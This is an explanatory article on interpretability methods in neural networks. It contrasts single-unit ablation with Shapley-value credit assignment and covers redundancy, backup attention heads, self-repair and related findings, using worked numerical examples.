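# Shapley values for neurons and groups of neurons, and why removing one unit at a time misleads

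## What does it mean to give a neuron credit for what a network does?

A trained neural network turns an input into an output through many small computations. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain networks by studying their internal workings, often want to know which of these computations produce a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. They usually switch off one part of the network, run the network again and measure how much performance falls. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, instead averages a part's contribution over many combinations of working and disabled parts. The two methods can give very different results for the same network.

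### The parts of a network

A neuron is the smallest part of a network. It takes numbers from earlier in the network, multiplies each by a weight set during training, adds the results, and usually passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The output is a single number, called the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of a layer form a list of numbers, or vector.

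In networks that process images, researchers often study units larger than a single neuron, such as convolutional filters. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position of an image, so it responds to the same pattern wherever the pattern occurs. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, treat each filter as one "neuron", which gives the image classifier Inception-v3 17,216 neurons.

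Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block consists of several attention heads running in parallel, each of which carries information from the vectors of some tokens to the vector of another. The feed-forward block then uses ordinary neurons to process each token's vector separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use to try out new methods, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

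Many recent models replace the single feed-forward block with a set of parallel ones, called experts. A small router selects a few experts for each token, and the layer's output is a weighted sum of their outputs. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, according to *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026). In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) use the same method to assign credit to neurons, to filters and to the 256 experts of the language model Mixtral 8x7B. "Unit" here means any part, up to a whole layer, that one can remove and credit in this way.

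*The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), describes the trade-off in choosing a unit. A network has few layers, so even slow methods can test all of them, but learning that a layer matters explains little about how it works. Neurons are much smaller units, but there are far more of them, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

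In a transformer, each head and feed-forward block adds its output to a shared running sum, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have written, and information stays in it unless a later unit writes something that cancels it. Removing a head therefore deletes one term from the sum. Two heads can write much the same thing, in which case later layers may still get the information they use with either one missing. Some models have more than one stream. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, studied in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026), has four in parallel.

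### A score for the behaviour

To divide credit among neurons, we first need a quantity to divide. A language model's last step is to compute a logit, a raw score that can take any value, for every token in its vocabulary. The model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the obvious wrong one is "John". Their main score was the logit difference:

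logit(Mary) − logit(John)

This equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56. A difference of that size means the model assigns the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two reasons to measure credit with the logit difference instead of counting correct answers. Subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels the effect of any unit that only makes names in general more likely. And because units add to a running sum, a unit's output tends to shift the logit difference by a fairly steady amount, whereas adding 2 to a logit can change a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Accuracy is cruder still. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations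 Support Causal Claims?*, points out that on a simple word-copying task where GPT-2 small is right 99.5% of the time, removing a head can make the model much less confident without changing any of its answers. The logit difference can mislead too, because it also rises when damage to the model lowers the wrong answer's logit more than the right one's.

A circuit is a set of units, with the connections between them, that is responsible for a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary-and-John task. One way to test such a proposal is to disable everything outside the circuit and check whether the score stays about the same.

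### Switching a unit off

Researchers call the switching-off ablation. They replace a unit's output with a value that carries no information about the current input, leave every weight as it was, and let the rest of the network compute onwards from there. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give formal definitions of the usual replacements. If a(x) is the unit's output on input x, then

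- zero ablation replaces a(x) with 0;
- mean ablation replaces it with the average of a over many inputs;
- resampled ablation replaces it with a(x′), the unit's output on some other input x′ drawn at random.

Suppose a head's output on the Mary-and-John sentence encodes both "this is a name" and "the name is Mary". Zero ablation deletes both. Mean ablation, with the average taken over sentences about many different people, blurs which name it is but keeps the fact that it is a name. Resampled ablation inserts a specific wrong name. Wang and colleagues preferred the mean because zero is an arbitrary number, and later units may have come to depend on a head's average output as a constant. For many units, the choice between zero and the mean hardly matters. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama found in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* that most of the attention neurons they examined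 have activations spread evenly around zero, so their mean is close to zero, though a minority do not. For other units, the choice matters a lot. On the Mary-and-John task, Li and Janson found that the least damaging constant they could find gave the median unit an effect only 11.1% as large as zero ablation did.

Code meant to remove one head can remove something else. GPT-2's code concatenates the outputs of a layer's twelve heads, then multiplies the result by a matrix that mixes them. Zeroing a head-sized slice after that multiplication removes part of the mixed output of all twelve heads. Huang found this mistake in existing code and compared it with the correct procedure, which zeroes the slice before the mixing. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two procedures were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

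Ablation lets us score any part of a network. Let N be the set of all units. A coalition S is the set of units left intact while the rest are ablated, and the value function V(S) is the network's score in that condition. V(N) is then the score of the whole network, and V(∅) the score with every unit ablated. Ghorbani and Zou stress that they never retrain the network after removing units, because retraining for every coalition would take far too much computation. Li and Janson's account suggests a better reason. The aim is to interpret this particular model, so nothing about it should change except the ablated unit's value, whereas retraining would measure how well a different network could perform.

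The quantity that most studies report is the single-unit effect, the drop in score when one unit i is ablated and all the others are intact:

V(N) − V(N without i)

Mueller and colleagues call the effect of removing a single unit its indirect effect, a term from causal inference. They describe testing every unit in turn as the most common approach when the set of units is finite. This takes one run of the network per unit, plus one run of the intact network.

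### Necessary, sufficient, or a share

People who call a unit "important" may have any of three things in mind.

People who credit a neuron with a behaviour may mean that the neuron is necessary, so the behaviour suffers without it. Removing only that neuron tests this directly, and careful authors conclude no more than this from the result. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), for example, a study of attention heads in reasoning models, treats a large drop under zero ablation only as evidence of necessity.

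They may instead mean that the unit is sufficient to produce the behaviour where it would otherwise be absent. The standard test is to transplant an activation from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains these methods to non-experts, gives an example in which the model first reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and then "The Colosseum is in". During the second run, the experimenter overwrites one activation with its value from the first. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift. The nearest equivalent for coalitions is to compare V({i}), the score with only unit i intact, with V(∅). The match is loose because the transplant goes into a network whose other units are still processing the second sentence.

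These two tests can disagree, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two imaginary circuits. In the first, the output requires both of two units, so removing either one destroys the output, but restoring either one alone does not bring it back. In the second, the output requires only one of the two units, no matter which, so restoring either one is enough, and removing either one changes nothing.

The gap also appears in real models. In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) studied a language model, Qwen3-14B, at the point where it chooses between two similar diagnosis codes for a hospital record. The score was the margin by which the model favoured the token it wrote over the alternatives. Ablating the three top-ranked heads (out of 1,600) removed 0.26 of that margin, but transplanting the same three into another patient's record restored only 0.05 of it. Ablating the top eight removed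 0.63, and transplanting them restored 0.69. The three heads therefore mattered to the choice, but they could restore almost none of the margin without some of the other five.

In the remaining sense, which the word "credit" suggests most naturally, a unit's credit is its share of the whole network's score. The shares must add up to the total, a requirement that Ghorbani and Zou make explicit. Tests of necessity or sufficiency don't guarantee that their results will add up this way.

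### A network with five units

A very small example makes the difference concrete. Imagine a network with five units, A to E, whose score (think of it as a logit difference) follows a simple rule. V(S) is the sum of

- 6 if A or B is intact (having both adds nothing further);
- 4 if C is intact;
- 2 if D and E are both intact.

The score is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 with everything intact and 0 with everything ablated, so there are 12 points to account for. A and B are redundant, because removing either one has no effect as long as the other remains. D and E show synergy, because together they achieve something that neither achieves alone. C's contribution doesn't depend on the others.

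Ablating only A leaves the score at 12, because B still provides the 6 points, so A's single-unit effect is 0. The same is true of B. Ablating only C lowers the score to 8, an effect of 4. Ablating either D or E removes the last 2 points, because neither unit can produce them alone. The table lists each unit's effect beside the score when that unit is the only one intact.

| Unit | Single-unit effect, V(N) − V(N without i) | Score with only this unit intact, V({i}) |
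|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | 8 | 16 |

Neither column sums to 12. The single-unit effects add up to less because they leave out the 6 points from A and B, even though they count the 2 points from D and E twice. The scores of units on their own add up to more because they count the 6 points twice, even though they leave out the 2 points. Only C, which doesn't interact with the other units, has the same figure in both columns.

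A researcher who tested the units one at a time and kept those with an effect would propose the circuit C, D, E. That circuit scores 6, half the full network's score, and omits the two units behind the largest single item.

Checking whether the effects add up to the full score wouldn't help either. If D and E were jointly worth 6 points instead of 2, the full score would be 16, and the single-unit effects would be 0, 0, 4, 6 and 6. These also sum to 16, even though A and B would still get no credit.

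## Why does removing one neuron or attention head often change so little?

The single-unit effect rests on an old idea, found in David Hume and later in the twentieth-century philosopher David Lewis, that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Ablation tests for causes in this sense. It works well when an effect has one cause and badly when it has several, as in the five-unit network, where unit B compensated for the loss of A. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses standard cases from philosophy to show how ablation fails. These cases also help with real networks, where researchers disagree about which case they are looking at.

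### Causes that a single removal misses

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. The rocks hit it at the same time, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have been enough, so the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. Removing one throw at a time therefore suggests that neither of them broke the bottle. This is overdetermination, in which several active causes are each sufficient for the same effect.

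Now suppose that Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's arrives, and that Billy's would have broken it otherwise. This is called preemption. Mueller expects ordinary ablation to find the active cause (Suzy's throw) and miss the idle one (Billy's). But ablation finds the active cause only if the idle one is an imperfect substitute. If the idle cause is a perfect substitute, removing Suzy's throw changes nothing, so ablation misses both causes.

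Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give a formula for a network with a perfect backup. Let q be 1 if the main unit is intact and 0 if it is ablated, and let b be 1 or 0 in the same way for the backup. The output is

q + (1 − q) × b

With the main unit intact, the output is 1 whatever the value of b. The output is still 1 with only the backup intact, and 0 with both ablated. In the intact network, the backup's single-unit effect and the gradient of the output with respect to it are both zero, so neither measure distinguishes it from a unit that does nothing. The backup's effect appears only after the main unit is ablated, which is the idea behind Gong and colleagues' proposed method for finding backups.

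A researcher who has found an active cause can detect preemption by removing that cause and seeing which units then begin to matter. Overdetermination gives no such starting point, and Mueller concludes that finding it may require searching over sets of units.

Saturation produces nearly the same result. Suppose two neurons feed a third, whose activation is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a curve that climbs from 0 and levels off just below 1. Without them, x is −3, and each adds 6 to it.

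| Neurons intact | Input x | Activation of the third neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | 0.05 |
| Either one | 3 | 0.95 |
| Both | 9 | 1.00 |

Ablating either neuron alone causes a drop of 0.05, but ablating both causes a drop of 0.95, about ten times the sum of the separate effects. The two neurons may respond to different things. Mueller imagines one that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a neuron that predicts country names. On a narrow set of questions, their effects could be almost identical.

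Careful measurement could detect a loss of 0.05, but researchers usually discard every unit whose effect falls below a chosen threshold. Mueller also warns that these omissions may not be random. Networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and a method that misses redundant causes would then miss those kinds more often.

A unit can also matter inside a network but hardly affect its output. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have lived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a neuron may strongly activate a second neuron while also triggering something that cancels the second neuron's effect.

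### Has anyone found true overdetermination in a language model?

Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had shown strict redundancy, where any one of several units is enough to produce the output, to be common. When several units push an output in the same direction, their effects usually add up, so ablating any one of them has a measurable effect. This is plausible because each unit's output is one term in the sum that forms the residual stream. Mueller thought redundancy in a looser sense was common, because engineers can delete many of a model's weights, or train a smaller model to imitate it, without losing much performance.

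Later work has not clearly filled the gap. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes overdetermination as ubiquitous in biological and artificial networks, but uses the word to mean redundancy, which is a weaker claim. According to Gong and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that standard methods for finding circuits can leave out parallel paths when either path alone would be enough. This is closer to the case of the two rocks.

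Some behaviours show the opposite pattern. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) examines why language models express too much confidence in their answers. Ablating the ten top-ranked units together had a much larger effect than ablating any one of them, but a markedly smaller effect than the sum of the ten single-unit effects. If the units had mainly been compensating for one another, the joint effect would have exceeded the sum. The smaller joint effect would be expected if the units work in a chain, because each removal breaks the same chain and the sum counts the same damage several times.

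### Main heads and backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-studied case of redundancy is the Mary-and-John task, formally called indirect object identification because the missing name is the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for this task that works in three steps.

1. Several heads detect that "John" has already appeared in the sentence.
2. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the weight that the last group of heads puts on "John".
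3. The last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head. Two other heads in the circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they pick out instead of raising it. Wang and colleagues call these negative name movers and speculate that they limit the model's losses when its prediction is wrong.

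Most types of head in the circuit came in several copies. To check for any name movers they had missed, Wang and colleagues ablated all three known ones at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads were now contributing to the right name. They called the eight strongest of these heads backup name movers and examined what they did in the intact network. Four closely resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, one put more weight on "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of the clause.

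Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own prompts and set the heads to zero, whereas Wang and colleagues had used the mean. The logit difference fell by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backups' direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 in the intact network to 1.68 after the ablation. Ablating the three name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of ablating each of the eleven heads alone.

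These heads are backups in the practical sense that they matter much more once other heads are missing. They are not idle causes in the strict sense, which would contribute nothing until the main cause was gone, because the 0.57 shows that together they were already contributing something.

To test whether the change in the backups was supporting the score, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers again while holding the backups at their values from the intact network. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. By subtraction, about 1.7 of the original 2.57 remained with the name movers ablated and the backups held fixed, so the backups cannot be the whole reason the behaviour survives.

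In the earlier study, Wang and colleagues found a similar result for feed-forward blocks. GPT-2 small still did the task well when they ablated any single block except the first, but it could not do the task at all when they ablated every block after the first. This could come from overdetermination or from many small effects that add up. Either way, it shows that a block isn't necessarily irrelevant just because the model does well without it.

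The usual test of a circuit compares its score with the full network's, and it would not have revealed the missing backups. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit with no backups and no negative name movers. Its score was within 0.1 of the full network's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46. The simpler circuit did worse only when they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the network and compared what was left. Even the 26-head circuit failed the hardest version of this test, in which they searched for damaging sets of heads one head at a time. After some removals, the circuit and network differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

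### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it does not depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Compensation therefore does not require dropout, although dropout may still encourage it.

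They used a Chinchilla model with about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated whole layers by replacing each layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, ignoring anything later layers do with that output. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can change their outputs in response, so it is a single-unit effect with a layer as the unit.

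For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is unexpected, because ablation removes the direct contribution and may disrupt later layers too. To see why, McGrath and colleagues recorded every later layer's direct effect before and after the ablation. In their main example, ablating layer 18's attention block increased the contribution of layer 20's and barely changed those of the other attention blocks. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

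McGrath and colleagues found a second response in the late feed-forward blocks. In the intact network, many of these blocks lower the logit of the preferred answer, which they call erasure. When an earlier attention block stopped promoting that answer, the feed-forward blocks lowered its logit less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

The balance between the two sources of compensation shifted with depth. A layer's direct effect was most closely related to the later compensation at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from feed-forward blocks erasing less, rather than from other attention blocks contributing more.

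McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show why the difference matters. A unit outputs x, which normally equals the input u, and a later unit adds f, so the total is x + f. Setting x to 0 leaves the total unchanged under either of two rules:

- erasure: f = −x, so the total is always 0;
- self-repair: f = 0 when x = u, and f = u otherwise, so the total is always u.

Ablating a single unit has zero effect both under erasure, where the unit's signal never reached the output, and under self-repair, where the signal did reach the output but a replacement was available. One ablation cannot distinguish between the two.

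### Individual heads on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues ablated entire layers, which is drastic. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on general text. Their main experiment used a million tokens of training data from Pythia-1B, a small open model, and they repeated the measurements on several other models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

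Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair. The repair was nearly always incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, ablating a helpful head even raised the logit of the right answer. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the size of that effect on a token hardly predicted how much damage ablation did. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single, simple explanation and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

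One involves no neurons or heads at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, a normalisation step divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller. S falls to a new value S′, and everything that remains is magnified. Rushing and Nanda derive the resulting change in the logit:

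change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

A tiny change in S can make a large difference because the first term is proportional to the whole logit. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other unit has changed its output.

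In one Pythia-160M head that showed this clearly, S fell on 91% of the tokens examined under resampled ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Averaged over many layers, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because the percentages are unstable when direct effects are small, and they had to cap each percentage between 0 and 100.

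The other mechanism is a finer-grained version of the erasure that McGrath and colleagues found. Suppose an early unit adds x to a logit, and a later unit responds to that signal by subtracting 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. If the early unit is ablated, the later unit no longer receives the signal and doesn't subtract, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and trace much of it to a few neurons at a time. In Llama-7B, they ablated one late head and examined the 11,008 neurons of the final feed-forward block. In over 40% of cases, a single neuron made up for 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons that compensated varied with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens.

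Rushing and Nanda also questioned whether backup name movers are a separate kind of head. These heads sometimes move names on general text without any ablation, and they also do so when given the input that the ordinary name movers would normally get. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can perform the same task, and that the earliest one to do so removes the signal that would have prompted the others. This fits a remark by Wang and colleagues that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but that parts may look redundant on a narrow slice of what the model does. However, Rushing and Nanda's informal impression was that some basic types of head, such as those that copy repeated sequences, do not seem to undergo self-repair.

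### The argument that nothing is recruited

All of these experiments compare a model with and without a given unit. This comparison cannot show whether a later unit switches on when a signal disappears or was already responding to the signal's strength. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the signal gradually in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, and they argue that the later unit was already responding to its strength.

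They asked four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether simple statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues set the core's activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) × Δ

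where m is the midpoint between its activations on the two partner statements and Δ is the activation on the partner minus the activation on the current statement. The number λ is the dose. At λ = +1 the core has its normal value, at λ = 0 it carries no information about which statement the model is reading, and at λ = −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite statement.

At each dose, they measured the contribution E of a later unit. They swapped that unit's activation for its value on the partner statement, at the matching dose, and recorded how much of the margin between the right and wrong answers disappeared. They report that E follows a straight line:

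E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. A unit with positive γ passes on the core's signal and is called a relay. A unit with negative γ contributes more as the core's signal weakens and is called a counterweight.

For one neuron in Mistral, the fitted line has an intercept (own) of −0.393 and a slope (γ) of −0.398. In the intact model (λ = +1), the line gives a contribution of −0.79, so the neuron works against the right answer. With the core's signal removed (λ = 0), the contribution is −0.39. A researcher running an ablation study would measure a gain of 0.40 from this neuron and might call it compensation. On the dose account, the contribution rises only because there is less of the core's signal for the neuron to oppose.

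Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, which they call directions because some are single neurons and others are fixed patterns in the output of a head or feed-forward block. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, with 52 acting as counterweights and 16 as relays. This ratio is weak evidence about networks in general, because they chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Their more informative finding is that the weights alone partly predict the size of γ. The better a unit's input weights matched the core's output, the larger its γ tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models.

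The straight line has weaker support. Ahmad and colleagues fitted it at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then checked it at +½ and −½, where it accounted for 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. But those doses lie between the fitted ones, and a gentle curve predicted the responses there better than the line did. The researchers accept that they have shown that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly straight. The response levels off beyond λ = −1. Each point is also an average over roughly 500 to 600 pairs of statements, so the response could look smooth even if a unit switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair.

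They then turned to GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Of the ten heads in the published circuit that come late enough to respond, seven fitted the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, a negative name mover that normally pushes against the right name, had a γ of −0.89, seven times the size of the next largest. Five of the six weaker heads were ones that Wang and colleagues had labelled backups. The largest response came from head 10.7, which is not a backup, and this may help explain why so much of the logit difference survived when Gong and colleagues froze the backups.

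The dose account could also explain some of the noise in earlier studies. Every ablation sets the unit to some dose, but the experimenter does not choose which. On the true-or-false task, resampling from a balanced set of statements is equally likely to leave the signal alone or invert it. Mean ablation gives a dose near zero on average, but the dose on individual prompts can be far from zero. For name mover 9.6, it fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for 9.9.

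### Does normalisation explain the response?

Ahmad and colleagues checked one unit each from Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and found that rescaling by the final normalisation step explained at most 4.5% of the response. Several of those units' contributions to the right answer had changed from negative to positive, which rescaling cannot cause because it multiplies everything by a positive number.

This does not necessarily contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because the experiments differ. Ahmad and colleagues swapped the core's activation for another realistic value, which need not shrink the residual stream, while deleting a head's contribution usually does. Ahmad and colleagues say their bound does not carry over to deletions, where normalisation has a real effect that needs controlling. The percentages also have different denominators, since Rushing and Nanda divided by the head's direct effect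 and Ahmad and colleagues by the later unit's response.

Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers while fixing the normalisation at its value in the intact network. The backup heads still kept about 80% of their increase in importance. Normalisation therefore matters for deletions, but most of the backups' response on this task has another source.

### What would separate the accounts

Researchers in this debate agree that removing a single unit can have a far smaller effect than the unit's direct contribution to the answer, and that later computation makes up for some of the loss, though usually not all of it, without any change to the weights. Much of this compensation comes from units that push against the answer and do so less after the removal. McGrath and colleagues found this in feed-forward blocks, Rushing and Nanda in individual neurons, and Ahmad and colleagues in most of the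 units they tested.

The disagreement is over whether there are also units that are idle in the intact network and start to contribute only after the damage. A straight line does not fully settle this, because a perfect backup can produce one too. In the formula for a perfect backup, q + (1 − q) × b, the backup's share, (1 − q) × b, rises from zero in a straight line as q falls from 1 to 0. The backup would have a negative γ and count as a counterweight, although it opposed nothing in the intact network. At least one of the units that Ahmad and colleagues list for Llama comes close to this, with an own of 0.002 and a γ of −0.002, which puts its normal contribution at about zero. Their results are evidence against a sudden switch in the units they tested, but they do not show that every unit that compensates was already working against the answer.

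Ablating the later unit first, while everything else is intact, is a better way to tell the cases apart. If that unit is an eraser, the score should rise. If it is an idle backup, the score should stay the same, and fall only when the earlier unit is removed too. If both units were already contributing to a saturated total, the score should fall slightly. Head 10.7 behaves like an eraser, while the backup name movers as a group seem closest to the last case, since they added 0.57 directly to the logit difference before anything was removed.

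The dose account can also be tested on new tasks. If compensation only continues an existing slope, then small changes to a unit in the intact network should predict how later units will respond when that unit is deleted, provided that normalisation is held fixed. A later unit that did not respond to small changes on individual prompts, but did respond past some threshold, would be a true switch. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out such units.

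## How does the Shapley value divide credit among neurons?

Ablating a backup unit has a different effect in the intact network than it does after the main unit is ablated. The Shapley value combines these two effects, and the unit's effects in every other partly ablated network, into a single number for that unit.

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players can form coalitions and each coalition earns a payoff. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

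We apply the rule to a network by treating its units as players and the score V(S) as the payoff of coalition S. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, did the same for living systems, including a worm in which other biologists had destroyed neurons with a laser. They had measurements for only 31 of the 256 possible combinations of eight neuron pairs, so they had to predict the rest. Artificial networks are easier to study, because a researcher can ablate any combination of units and then restore them.

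### The average over orders

Suppose that every unit starts out ablated, and that a researcher restores them one at a time in a random order. Each unit's marginal contribution is the change in the score at the moment it comes back. The Shapley value φ(i) is unit i's marginal contribution averaged over all possible orders. With n units there are n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so

φ(i) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [V(P with i) − V(P)]

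where P is the set of units that come before i in the order.

Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024), in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, give an example with three neurons in one layer. The network is 90% accurate with all three intact and 10% accurate with all three ablated. Neuron 1 adds 45 percentage points when it comes first, which happens in two of the six orders. It adds 15 or 35 points when it comes second, depending on which neuron is already there, and 5 points in the two orders where it comes last. Its Shapley value is

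(45 + 45 + 15 + 35 + 5 + 5) / 6 = 25

Its single-unit effect is only 5 because ablating one neuron in the intact network measures the same change as restoring that neuron last. The other two neurons get about 25 and 30, so the three values add up to the 80-point difference between 10% and 90%.

### The weighted sum over coalitions

Many orders place the same units before i, and i makes the same marginal contribution in all of them. Grouping these orders gives the other common form of the formula:

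φ(i) = the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of w(S) × [V(S with i) − V(S)]

w(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

Here |S| is the number of units in S. The weight w(S) is the share of orders in which exactly the units of S come before i. Those units can be arranged in |S|! ways, and the units after i can be arranged in (n − |S| − 1)! ways.

The weights follow from the fact that unit i is equally likely to be in any position in a random order. Each coalition size therefore gets the same total weight, 1/n, which is divided equally among the coalitions of that size. For a network of five units, the weights are as follows.

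| Other units already intact | Number of such coalitions | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/20 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/30 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/20 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The last row is the single-unit effect, which always has a weight of 1/n in the Shapley value. For one of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, that weight would be 1/144.

An exact calculation requires the scores of all 2ⁿ coalitions, which is easy when n is small. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the importance of an attention head among its three inputs. The query and key determine which tokens the head reads from, and the value determines what it copies. Each input is either intact (taken from the original prompt) or ablated (taken from a contrasting one), so each head has only eight coalitions. Treating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small as units would require scoring about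 2 × 10⁴³ coalitions, so for larger sets of units researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample of orders.

### The five-unit network again

The five-unit network from earlier scores 6 points if A or B is intact, 4 if C is intact, and 2 if D and E are both intact. The units can be ordered in 120 ways, but we don't need to list them. Credit for the 6 points depends only on which of A and B comes first.

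| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A before B | 6 | 0 |
| B before A | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

C adds 4 points wherever it comes in the order. D and E work in the opposite way to A and B. Whichever comes later completes the pair and adds 2 points. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each gets 1 point.

| Unit | Single-unit effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 3 |
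| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 8 | 12 |

The Shapley values add up to the full score of 12 because every order starts at V(∅) and ends at V(N). The units' contributions in any order therefore add up to V(N) − V(∅), and so do their averages over all orders. In the order D, B, A, C, E, for example, the units add 0, 6, 0, 4 and 2.

A researcher who kept the three units with the highest Shapley values would choose A, B and C, which together score 10, compared with 6 for the circuit suggested by the single-unit effects. But A and C alone also score 10, and the researcher couldn't tell from the Shapley values that B is unnecessary when A is present.

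### Four conditions

There are many other ways to average a unit's marginal contributions. The usual argument for Shapley's is that no other rule satisfies all four of these conditions, or axioms:

- efficiency: the values of all the units add up to V(N) − V(∅);
- symmetry: if swapping unit i for unit j never changes the score of a coalition, i and j get the same value;
- null player: a unit that never changes the score, whichever coalition it joins, gets zero;
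- additivity: if one score is the sum of two others, a unit's value for that score is the sum of its values for the other two.

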